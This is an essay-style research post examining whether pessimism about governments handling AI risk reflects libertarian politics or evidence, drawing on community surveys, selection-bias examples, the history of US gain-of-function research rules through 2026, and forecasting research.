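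The 2024 census included a question on whether power should be more centralised or more dispersed. Of 215 people, 61% leaned towards dispersing it and 8% towards centralising it. That majority is far too large to come from libertarians alone. However, "power" includes corporate power, so someone who fears a few AI firms controlling everything might answer "dispersed" and, for the same reason, want a strong regulator.

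Some of the distrust may be of particular politicians. Only 7.4% of Astral Codex Ten respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump around the start of his second term, up from 4.3% a year earlier. A reader who expected the US government to handle AI badly in 2025 could have been thinking mainly of him. Asking the same person about the European Commission, or about a US government under another president, would help separate distrust of Trump from distrust of government in general.

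### How much could libertarians explain?

Suppose libertarians make up 28% of a community and give governments a 10% chance of acting adequately on AI, while everyone else gives them 30%. These probabilities are invented, but the gap between them is large. The community's average is then 24.4%. Replacing every libertarian with someone who shares the others' view would raise the average to 30%, an increase of less than six percentage points.

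Most of the pessimism in this example therefore comes from people who aren't libertarians. Libertarians may also influence what the others believe, which is closer to what JWS was suggesting, but a count of libertarians can't show that. Showing it would take evidence that other people became more pessimistic about governments after joining, or that the heaviest readers of libertarian writers changed their minds the most.

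### Data on politics and AI risk in the same people

To test the libertarian explanation properly, researchers would have to ask each person how much they trust government in general, how dangerous they think AI is, and what they expect governments to do about that danger. Several surveys already cover the first two questions in some form.

Astral Codex Ten has the largest dataset. The answers of about 5,500 people who agreed to share them are free to download, though the public file leaves out some political questions that might get people into trouble. The survey covered both political affiliation and existential risk from AI. 17% were extremely worried about AI risk, 26% somewhat worried and 22% neutral, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. The published results and the comparison with the General Social Survey report politics and worry separately, so neither shows whether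 the extremely worried readers are more libertarian than the rest.

The 2024 LessWrong census also has both kinds of answer, and adds the question about dispersing power. The median respondent gave a 30% probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Any cause counts, so someone worried about engineered pandemics could give a high number without thinking AI is dangerous.

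Trying the same thing with the 2023 census requires care. The heading referred to the risk of a global catastrophe, but the question below it was about the probability of reaching 2100 *without* one. The median answer was 65%. If most people answered the question rather than the heading, they put the risk at about 35%, close to the corrected result a year later. Reading the 65% as a risk would make the optimists look like pessimists and could reverse any relationship with politics.

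AE Studio has also released its raw data. It covers fewer people than the two larger surveys but, unlike them, includes political views and liberty scores for people who work on alignment. An analysis of 125 people would detect a strong relationship between distrust and fear of AI but could easily miss a weak one.

It's harder to find out about the general public. The General Social Survey regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in institutions, including Congress and the executive branch. In 2024 it also asked about 1,500 respondents how worried they were about AI, and 40% were somewhat worried and 28% extremely worried. These answers don't show that the public is more alarmed than the rationalists, because, as *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* points out, the question was about AI taking over many human jobs. The paper's comparison also leaves out confidence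 in institutions. Someone could compare the answers about confidence and AI for any respondents who were asked about both, but this would show whether distrustful people fear unemployment, not whether they fear extinction.

None of the published results from these surveys includes a forecast of how governments will respond to AI, so they could at most show whether libertarians worry more or less about AI than other people do. The critics' claim is about what people expect of governments, and it could be true even if libertarians and social democrats were equally afraid of AI.

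### Can insiders tell what their community thinks?

Without better data, people tend to rely on insiders' impressions, as JWS did, but these may be unreliable. In AE Studio's surveys, respondents gave their own opinions and then predicted what their community as a whole would say, and their predictions were often wrong.

Effective altruists, for example, gave AI risk an average rating of 3.84 as a cause to work on, where 5 meant "very promising", but had predicted an average of 4.43. They expected more than 40% to agree that the movement's main focus should be longtermist causes, those chosen for their effect on the far future, but only about a quarter did. The alignment researchers predicted well which research directions their colleagues favoured, but did worse on other subjects. They wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years.

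Alexander was similarly surprised by his readers. The comments under his posts on crime seemed full of people demanding harsher punishments, but in the survey, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

People who comment a lot can make their opinions seem much more common than they are. Contempt for government could be one of these opinions, because it makes for memorable comments, whereas someone who thinks the food safety agency does a decent job has little reason to mention it in a discussion of AI. But contempt for government could also be more common than it appears, if members keep it to themselves because they think it will make them look naive or partisan.

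### Why campaigners can give the wrong impression

The libertarians who campaign about AI risk could be terrified of AI even if libertarians in general are only as worried as everyone else. A critic who knows AI risk mainly through its campaigners may therefore be too quick to conclude that libertarian politics makes people more afraid of AI.

Imagine 100 libertarians and 100 other people. In each group, 50 are mildly worried about AI, 30 are moderately worried and 20 are extremely worried. The libertarians dislike regulation, so they support regulating AI only if they are extremely worried. The others support it if they are at least moderately worried.

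| | Libertarians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly worried | 50 | 50 |
| Moderately worried | 30 | 30 |
| Extremely worried | 20 | 20 |
| Support regulation | 20 | 50 |
| Supporters who are extremely worried | 100% | 40% |

Every libertarian who supports regulation is extremely worried, compared with 40% of the other supporters. The 80 less worried libertarians never joined the campaign, so the critic never met them. This is an example of Berkson's bias, in which choosing people partly by two characteristics creates a relationship between those characteristics that doesn't exist in the wider population. The statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in studies of hospital patients.

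The same selection makes libertarians seem less common than they are. They make up half of the 200 extremely worried people but only 20 of the 70 supporters, or 29%. Someone who counted libertarians at a campaign meeting would wrongly conclude that most extremely worried people are not libertarians.

Selection can also hide a real relationship, which matters for anyone using the Astral Codex Ten file to settle the question. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are libertarians and 200 are very worried about AI. If the two are unrelated, 40 people will be both. Suppose a forum attracts everyone who is libertarian or very worried, and nobody else. It will have 360 members. Only 20% of its libertarians will be very worried, but all of its other members will be, because non-libertarians join only if they are very worried.

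Many people come to LessWrong because they are worried about AI, and others probably come because they enjoy arguing with people who share their politics. This makes libertarians on the forum seem less worried, relative to other members, than libertarians are relative to the public. So even if data from the forum showed no link between libertarianism and worry, there might still be one in the general population. A survey could avoid this problem by recruiting people regardless of their politics or interest in AI, as the General Social Survey does, and asking them about the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as AI's effect on jobs.

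## Do past government responses to danger justify the pessimism?

Many governance pessimists would say they learned to expect little from governments by watching them, and they most often cite COVID. In their view, governments didn't take obvious steps to prevent another pandemic even after one had killed millions of people. If that is right, it is hard to see why some early harm from AI would lead governments to do more.

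### COVID as a practice run

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a 2022 LessWrong post, Nate Soares (So8res) argued that COVID had been a warning shot for biological risks and that governments had wasted it. In early 2021 he had been telling effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments behave sensibly about those risks, as practice for AI. He had in mind a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. He told them that if they couldn't get the world to agree on that after a pandemic, they wouldn't get it to agree on AI.

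Soares's argument doesn't depend on whether COVID came from a laboratory, which people still dispute, because a pandemic of any origin shows how much damage a new pathogen can do.

He thought a ban would be much easier than governing AI, for several reasons. Public bodies pay for many of the laboratories, so a government could stop much of the work by withholding money. By his account, the only economic force behind the research was half a dozen scientists who found it cool and thought it might help, whereas AI companies have enormous sums at stake. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe is also more abstract than the case for fearing a pandemic, which everyone had just been through.

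By October 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". There was no prospect of a global ban. The US government was still funding research that he believed made pandemics more likely, and it was spending little on things that might help, such as the capacity to make vaccines.

The first of two replies Soares considered was that AI might go well without governments doing anything very large or precise. He admitted that he didn't really understand this view, and guessed that people who hold it might only want the state not to break up a company that was about to solve alignment. They are assuming that governments would need to do little that is difficult, and evidence about pandemics can't show that this assumption is wrong.

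The other reply was that officials listen to senior people, and the effective altruists who worked on pandemics were still young and little known. After another twenty years they would have more influence. Soares had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to start acting sensibly after a warning shot has to explain why reasonable people will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

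The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how a demonstration of AI's abilities would lead governments to cooperate in preventing dangerous AI "in a world which does not actually ban gain-of-function research". A LessWrong commenter told people who hoped to influence AI policy to "solve a ban on gain-of-function research first", arguing that they would gain useful experience if they succeeded and lose their dangerous optimism sooner if they failed.

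### How hard had anyone tried?

A failed campaign is evidence about governments only if the campaign was serious. Readers of Soares's post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the valiant effort he mentioned had involved, and got few answers. One person described how Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better bill. By this account, supporters of the funding had the connections to get it onto the agenda but not the power to protect it from competing interests, and nobody had done much to build public support. Congress's failure to fund preparedness is weak evidence about whether it would have banned an experiment.

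A reader in Britain came out of the pandemic with the opposite impression, that influencing policy was easy and too few people were trying. Another pointed out that campaigners outside effective altruism expect a major law to take six to ten years, with several defeats on the way, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare win the right to negotiate drug prices. By that standard, Soares judged the results too early, less than three years after the pandemic began. This is a fair criticism of his evidence, but it is less reassuring about AI, because people who expect superhuman AI within a few years don't think there is time for six to ten years of lobbying.

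Some readers had never expected warning shots to work through governments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, said he had always hoped warning shots would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to AI risk. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected them to bring more people into alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety methods.

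The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate how likely a warning shot is to make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. He gave a 75% chance that at least one would happen, a 50% chance that the AI safety community would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that it would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then be enough. The product is about 0.66%. Lifland said the last number was so low because AI risk is very hard to do anything about. Even if he had been certain that the community could get its plan carried out, the total would have been under 2%.

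### Too slow to act, or too quick to forbid?

Richard Ngo drew a different lesson from the pandemic in a discussion with Yudkowsky. He thought the response to COVID partly showed how wary people are of new technology. In his view, strong forces hold back useful work on vaccines, nuclear power, genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), even when the work has great economic or strategic importance. AI might meet the same kind of opposition.

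Yudkowsky complained that Ngo had taken a massive failure and searched for an abstract description of it that implied governments would do exactly the right thing next time. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky added that a world like the one Ngo described would have no gain-of-function research.

Ngo replied that he wasn't predicting a ban on every dangerous technology, or even on the worst ones. He said that if the forces opposed to new technology were anywhere near rational, gain-of-function research would be one of their first targets. They had once stopped it, he added, but the ban hadn't lasted. He claimed only that his reading wasn't absurd, and that anyone who wanted to rule out serious opposition to AI would have to argue for that conclusion.

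I think Ngo was right that COVID doesn't show that governments are generally unwilling to restrict things. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and regulators refused to let people take unapproved vaccines while thousands were dying every day. But how firmly they restricted something was not closely related to how dangerous it was. This supports Barnett's expectation of many AI rules better than an expectation of none, but it offers little help to someone who needs governments to restrict one particular danger correctly.

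### Can governments fail at an easy task and manage a harder one?

Soares's inference from pandemics to AI assumes that a government's performance on one subject is a good guide to its performance on another. The only counterargument Kokotajlo found viable was that governments are "big and diverse and crazy", so one could fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. On this view, COVID is a single example that isn't overwhelming evidence.

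In the illustrative model of the difficulty threshold, a government's scores on different subjects each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A ban on gain-of-function research needs a score of at least 0, and governing AI needs at least 1. Before anyone sees any evidence, the chance of success on AI is 16%. If the government then fails at the ban, the effect on the AI forecast depends on the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if performance on one subject fully determines performance on the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

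| Correlation between subjects | Chance of success on AI after failing at the ban |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 2% |
| 1 | 0% |

Soares's argument is nearly decisive at the bottom of the table but worthless at the top. The table's figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real correlation, but people on LessWrong have offered some reasons to think it is fairly low.

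One commenter argued that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was in charge of gain-of-function research, and that this decades-old bureaucracy dislikes listening to outsiders. No agency was in charge of AI in the same way, the commenter said, and officials kept asking experts what to do about it. Another commenter suggested looking at COVID from a state's point of view. In this account, the pandemic was terrible for people but left governments with more power relative to everyone else, so they had less reason to fear a repeat. This commenter expected governments to react to AI, though not necessarily helpfully.

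There was also some evidence that governments were treating AI and gain-of-function research differently. On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares's post, the US government announced sweeping controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A commenter called the controls massive, disruptive, costly and unprecedented, knew of nothing comparable on gain-of-function research, and thought this should settle whether officials would handle the two alike. The controls do show that the government would impose large costs on a profitable industry for a goal it cared about, but that goal was mainly to stay ahead of China. One of Soares's readers asked whether it helps if the US takes AI seriously and therefore hurries to build the dangerous system first.

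Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought someone might reasonably reply to Wentworth that government performance is mostly random and gain-of-function research is a single case. But he wanted anyone making that argument to collect more cases and work out a base rate, the share of similar cases that went well. He also asked what would improve the odds and whether anyone could try it on gain-of-function research.

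### Dangers that governments dealt with

Critics of the COVID argument have offered many other cases. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum listed Y2K, the Nunn-Lugar programme, asteroid tracking and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Nunn-Lugar is probably the most impressive of them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four newly independent countries, some of which could barely pay the soldiers guarding them. Congress passed a law, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, under which the US paid to secure and dismantle its former enemy's weapons. By 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their warheads. Over about two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy some 900 intercontinental missiles. No disaster prompted this work, but the owners of the weapons were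 short of money and the US was offering to pay.

The record on asteroids is more mixed. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. In 2011, about three years late, it announced that astronomers had found 93% of them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found only around 40% by then. An optimist can fairly say that the government dealt with the worst danger first, but a pessimist can reply that it missed both deadlines even with no opposition, secrecy or rival country to worry about.

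Non-proliferation is the case most like AI, because governments had to give up something valuable to them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The commenter Mau thought that keeping the number so low had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since countries have much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons. If so, governments have failed at an easier task and succeeded at a harder one, which was Kokotajlo's point. Another commenter, LawrenceC, granted that non-proliferation was harder but noted that the US and the Soviet Union both wanted it and could pressure the smaller countries they protected, whereas it is not clear who would pressure the US and China over AI.

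Y2K is weaker evidence than it looks. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. The US spent something like $100 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few problems, so we don't know how bad it would have been without the repairs.

Kokotajlo tentatively suggested the ban on biological weapons as an example. The treaty came into force in 1975, and most countries seem to have kept to it, but the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. This gives pessimists who worry about secret AI projects a reason to remain pessimistic.

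### How the choice of cases sets the base rate

The table lists eight dangers that came up in these discussions, or that belong naturally beside them. The last column gives a rough judgement.

| Danger | Outcome | Did powerful people badly want to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Few serious failures | No |
| Former Soviet warheads | More than 7,600 deactivated | Some did |
| Asteroids over 1 km | 93% found by 2011 | No |
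| Asteroids over 140 m | About 40% found by 2020 | No |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Nine armed states | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Declared stockpiles gone by 2023 | Not much |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Almost entirely phased out | Only until substitutes existed |
| Pandemics, after COVID | $30 billion dropped from a bill | No |

If we count the smaller asteroids and the pandemic money as failures and everything else as a success, governments succeeded in six cases out of eight. Someone who lists COVID, climate change, public debt and (as of 2022) gain-of-function research would find no successes in four cases. The result also depends on how we group the cases. If we treat the two asteroid searches as one programme, governments succeeded in six cases out of seven if we count that programme as a success, and five out of seven if we don't.

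A better method is to ask which features made governments succeed and then check whether AI has them. The reader who listed Y2K and Nunn-Lugar suggested that it matters whether the danger threatens the decision-makers personally, whether the harm comes suddenly, and whether officials already have a response available. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Soares's post, recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had once looked into bans and concluded that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out not to be very useful in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that destroy ozone with others that worked as well.

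AI fails Sandberg's test badly, as LawrenceC pointed out, because it is useful to armies and extremely profitable to companies. Nuclear weapons are the only case in the table in which powerful people badly wanted the dangerous thing and had no substitute, and one case can hardly establish a base rate. That case went better than Kennedy feared, but nine countries still have the bomb, and a pessimist who believes that one badly designed AI could kill everyone would not consider that a success.

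*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post, compares an AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station rather than to COVID. Nobody is conclusively known to have died from the accident, but the post says it led to the strict rules activists wanted, which made new plants uneconomical. The post argues that a disease is a natural event for which nobody obviously has to answer, whereas a meltdown gives the public an industry to blame. It adds that big technology companies are already unpopular.

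The comparison has some problems. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, so the accident wasn't the only cause. Readers of the post also noted that a country can prevent its own meltdowns alone, but not a pandemic or a rogue AI. One doubted that people would agree that an AI was to blame. If a nuclear warhead went off in a city, some experts might suspect that an AI had hacked the controls, while others suspected human hackers, terrorists or an accident. There might be a fairly convincing case against the AI a year later, but the story would no longer be news.

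### The American rules, from 2014 to 2025

Soares and the others named their test in advance, so we can follow what happened to it. In October 2014, long before COVID, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories. This looks like a quick response to a fairly mild warning shot.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, and added an extra layer of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Some research that the pause was meant to stop may also have gone ahead while it was in force. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how a committee of NIH scientists let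 a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan proceed in mid-2016. The group, which campaigns against this kind of research, accuses the committee of relying on assumptions instead of checking. This is roughly what Ngo meant when he said that the ban hadn't stuck.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities spent the year preparing for it, but the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order required the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, and to have agencies suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until then.

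NIH stopped accepting applications for the work two days after the order. In June, according to the University of Maine, NIH ended support for projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight and suspended the rest. The replacement policy was due at the start of September 2025, but the White House released it nearly eleven months late, on 28 July 2026.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home or abroad. It defines research as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an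 extinct pathogen.

The policy also creates a second category, potential gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" lead to one of the same results. Agencies may fund this work if an independent review body advises that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy's effect therefore depends heavily on how reviewers distinguish a substantial risk from a mere possibility. If they set a high bar for substantial risk, much of the work that Soares wanted to stop could continue in the second category.

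Scientists themselves must first state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and the review body may check up to a quarter of those declared to fall into neither. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties are heavy enough to make a university careful, but they deter only institutions that want federal money.

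The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't forbid privately funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the US would need a further law. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded experiments of this kind once a year, and a working group will consider further measures. Bills have been before Congress, including one to set up a research security board, but in 2025 the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety. The policy encourages other countries to stop such research but doesn't bind them.

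The American Society for Microbiology thinks the rules cover such broad categories of research that shutting it all down would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy officer would rather the government spent money on safe facilities and training. If the society is right, this is the kind of failure that someone who expects bad rules would have predicted. But a society of microbiologists would probably object to a rule that stops some of them from working, even if the rule were a good one.

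### Has the guidance appeared?

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to give universities detailed guidance. The guidance was due on 17 November 2026, counting from the policy's date of 20 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release, which moves the deadline to 25 November. The policy isn't quite consistent about the deadline, because an opening section gives department heads 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

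In early September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged research as paused until the agency settled its own requirements. Neither the guidance nor the review body seems to have appeared by late November, though an agency could have published something that few people noticed.

In this unusual case, delay makes the restriction tighter, which suits pessimists who want less of this research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on the day of the release, explains that the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body exist. Projects in the "potential" category can then go forward for review. Until then, they cannot receive federal money.

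The same executive order called for new rules on screening synthetic DNA orders, and these show that late guidance can still arrive. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that a stricter screening standard would apply from 13 October and that the government hadn't yet issued the guidance it had promised beforehand. By 21 November, Homeland Security Newswire had linked to a *Science* report on new federal rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which had drawn "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

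### Did governments pass the test?

Whether governments passed the test depends on whose test is used. Soares asked whether the world could coordinate on a ban, and it hasn't. One country, the US, has stopped funding some of the research, more than five years after the pandemic began. The commenter who told people to secure a ban first didn't specify how broad it had to be, so a federal funding ban might count as a partial pass. In 2022 Soares also complained that the government was still funding research that made things worse, which has largely stopped being true of the US since May 2025.

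The result is evidence against the view that governments do nothing, but much weaker evidence against the view that they act late or badly. The rules have also changed direction several times. One administration began a pause, the next lifted it, and a third wrote a policy that its successor threw out the day before it was due to start. The present ban rests on an executive order and could also be reversed. A three-year lapse in a chemical ban would do limited damage, but Yudkowsky thinks a lapse in a ban on superintelligence could be fatal.

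There is also little sign that the restriction came about because sensible advisers became more senior, a possibility Soares had discussed. The policy came from an administration whose supporters blame the pandemic on a laboratory in Wuhan and on the American officials who helped to fund it. Salgado (2026) illustrates this mood in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*. She calls it almost certain that scientists made the virus and let it escape, and points out that NIH announced the policy the day before Anthony Fauci, the former head of its infectious disease institute, appeared before the Senate. Partisanship doesn't fully explain the policy, since the Biden administration had also wanted tighter oversight, but the restriction became a ban once the people in power thought they knew who was to blame for the pandemic.

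This fits the argument about Three Mile Island rather well. The LessWrong post claimed that American laboratories escaped regulation after COVID because the public didn't blame them. If blame moves governments to act, an AI disaster with an obvious corporate culprit could produce a fast and severe response. But rules written in anger tend to target whoever is blamed. The post-COVID rules forbid federally funded work in countries of concern but leave an American company free to do similar experiments with its own money.

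An example with invented numbers may help show how far all this should move anyone's forecast. Suppose someone thinks the three possible outcomes of the test had the following chances, depending on whether governments will eventually act adequately on AI.

| Outcome by late 2026 | If governments will act adequately on AI | If they won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban soon after COVID | 40% | 5% | 8 |
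| Late or partial restriction | 40% | 35% | 1.1 |
| No restriction | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

If she started at 50%, her estimate should have fallen to 39% by October 2022, when she could rule out the first row. It should then have risen to 53% when she learned that the outcome was the second row. If there had been no restriction at all, it would have fallen to 25%. On these numbers, the later outcome roughly cancels the discouraging evidence of 2022, and the evidence as a whole is close to uninformative. Someone who thinks that even hopeless governments often produce a late, partial ban would put the ratio below 1 and end up slightly more pessimistic than she started.

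Neither Soares nor Wentworth appears to have said publicly how he would judge the result. In 2022, a reader asked Soares whether a restriction within the next year would noticeably change his view of warning shots. A defender of his argument, answering another critic, wrote that AI is so much harder than anything governments have managed that the conclusion hardly needed more data. In this view, even if governments had responded to COVID as sensibly as they did to Y2K, they would still have been far short of what AI requires.

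That position may be consistent, but it makes the test less important. If a ban would barely have raised someone's hopes, the lack of one can't have been much reason to lose them, unless she had been almost certain that a ban would come. Such a pessimist is relying on the difficulty of AI and using COVID only as an illustration. For people who did treat gain-of-function research as a serious test of what governments can do, the events of 2025 and 2026 are a reason to be somewhat less sure that governments won't act, but not a strong reason to expect that the action will be enough.

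## How would distrust show up in forecasts, and how could it be measured?

Pessimists and their critics may both be wrong about why pessimists expect governments to fail. Forecasts are a better guide than either side's account because anyone can compare them with other people's forecasts and eventually with what happened.

### Tetlock's experts

From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He usually offered them three possible futures, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same, and asked for the probability of each. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did roughly as well as someone who gave all three futures the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

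Liberal experts were about as accurate as conservative ones, and optimists about as accurate as pessimists. Their style of reasoning mattered more. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own subjects. This suggests that a low opinion of government needn't make a person's forecasts less accurate, but that using it to explain everything might.

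Tetlock also studied what experts said when they turned out to be wrong. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power. After it fell, they were especially likely to think that the hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 had almost succeeded. Other experts said that they had only got the timing wrong, or that something outside their subject had interfered. People whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong.

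To measure this, he had asked some experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival's view was right. Their answers determined how much Bayes' rule required them to change their confidence in their own view once they knew the outcome. When the outcome counted against their view, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%.

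A pessimist who predicted that no government would regulate AI, and then watched one do it, could make similar excuses. She might say that the bill nearly failed or that the next administration will repeal it. Such excuses are sometimes true, as with the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research, but they are more convincing if she mentioned the possibility before the bill passed.

### One hospital, two owners

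Distrust can also affect how people read facts about a public body. Hvidman and Andersen tested this in *Perceptions of Public and Private Performance* (2016) by giving university students in Denmark the same short description of a hospital, except that some read that it was public and others that it was private. Half of the students, chosen at random, also read the result of an outside consultant's evaluation, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the evidence. Students who were told the hospital was public judged it more harshly. John Marvel, an American scholar of public administration, had argued in 2015 that widespread negative stereotypes lower people's ratings of public services.

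But when *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs* repeated the Danish experiment in the United States, the bias didn't appear. Americans rated public hospitals no worse than private ones on efficiency, effectiveness, red tape or benevolence. A good evaluation didn't raise their ratings of either kind of hospital. Polls have found that as few as 17% of Americans trust the government in Washington to do what is right, so people can apparently distrust the government in general and still judge a particular public hospital fairly. A pessimist's hostile remarks about government may therefore be a weak predictor of how she would forecast the work of an AI testing agency.

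Hvidman (2019), in *Citizens' evaluations of the public sector*, ran two large experiments on representative samples of Danes. People could see public organisations as less effective than private ones but fairer in distributing what they provided. The negative views also seemed to be concentrated in a subgroup, depending on personal beliefs. If AI risk pessimists are similar, a community average could hide a very distrustful minority, so it would be better to measure each forecaster's distrust separately.

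How researchers ask also affects the answers they get. Oliver James and Gregg Van Ryzin led some Americans to think about politics and others to think about their own need for health care, then showed them evidence about the Affordable Care Act. Those who had been thinking about politics judged the evidence with more partisan bias.

Nobody seems to have run the hospital experiment with AI risk pessimists, but it would be easy to adapt. Everyone could read that an organisation had tested ten AI models with hidden dangerous abilities and detected those abilities in seven. Half would read that the organisation was a government institute, and half that it was a private auditor. If pessimists expected the institute to do worse than the auditor on the next ten models, that would show distrust of government specifically. If they expected both to fail against a more capable model, their pessimism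 would probably reflect how difficult they think the task is.

### Signs of distrust in AI forecasts

Someone who distrusts government in general should also be pessimistic about government projects unrelated to AI, such as whether a city will finish a railway on time or a country will meet its vaccination target. If she is much more pessimistic about AI than about these, she probably has a reason beyond general distrust. General distrust becomes a more likely explanation if she is equally pessimistic about all of them, though she may also be right, since governments do miss deadlines.

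Another sign of distrust is that a pessimist's forecast hardly changes when the assumptions about AI do. A researcher could ask her how likely governments are to do enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if only one company in the world can build the most dangerous systems. If her answer stays below 1% whatever she is told about AI, her pessimism doesn't come from her beliefs about AI. In the illustrative model of the difficulty threshold, an easier problem made even the distrustful observer much more hopeful. The researcher has to ask whether governments will do enough rather than whether they will pass a strict law, because easier alignment could frighten fewer people and so make a strict law less likely.

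The researcher could then change the assumptions about government instead, by asking her to imagine the most competent civil service she can. If that makes her much more hopeful, much of her pessimism comes from her view of officials.

Distrust may also show in how a forecaster responds to good and bad news. Suppose she puts the chance of adequate government action at 10%. She also gives a law on AI testing a 60% chance of passing if governments will act adequately and a 20% chance if they won't. These numbers imply that the law's passage should raise her estimate to 25% and its defeat should lower it to about 5%. If she would go down to 5% after a defeat but up to only 13% after a victory, she is making the full adjustment for bad news but only a fifth of it for good news. One such pair of updates could be a mistake, but a long run of them would be hard to explain by anything other than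 distrust.

Bowes and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to political ideology in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They defined a rigid belief as one that responds less to evidence, and studied how rigidity varies with ideology in 6,181 Americans. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the test together, so that neither side can easily dismiss the result. This method would suit the dispute over AI governance pessimism, in which pessimists and their critics each think the other side is rationalising.

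### Risk models with no term for government

JWS complained that well-known forecasting models leave out society's response. Leaving it out can greatly raise the estimated risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will build an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that governments and everyone else will then fail to stop it. The risk is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Leaving out the response is equivalent to assuming it will fail, which gives a risk of 50%.

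*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023, with Tetlock as one of the researchers, and brought together eleven people "concerned" about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

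Thinking harder about regulation, which had not really been "part of my original model", led one concerned participant to lower this estimate from 21% to 18% during the project. Another, who had already included coordination to slow or stop AI in the forecast, went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public attitudes that spring had made coordination seem more likely.

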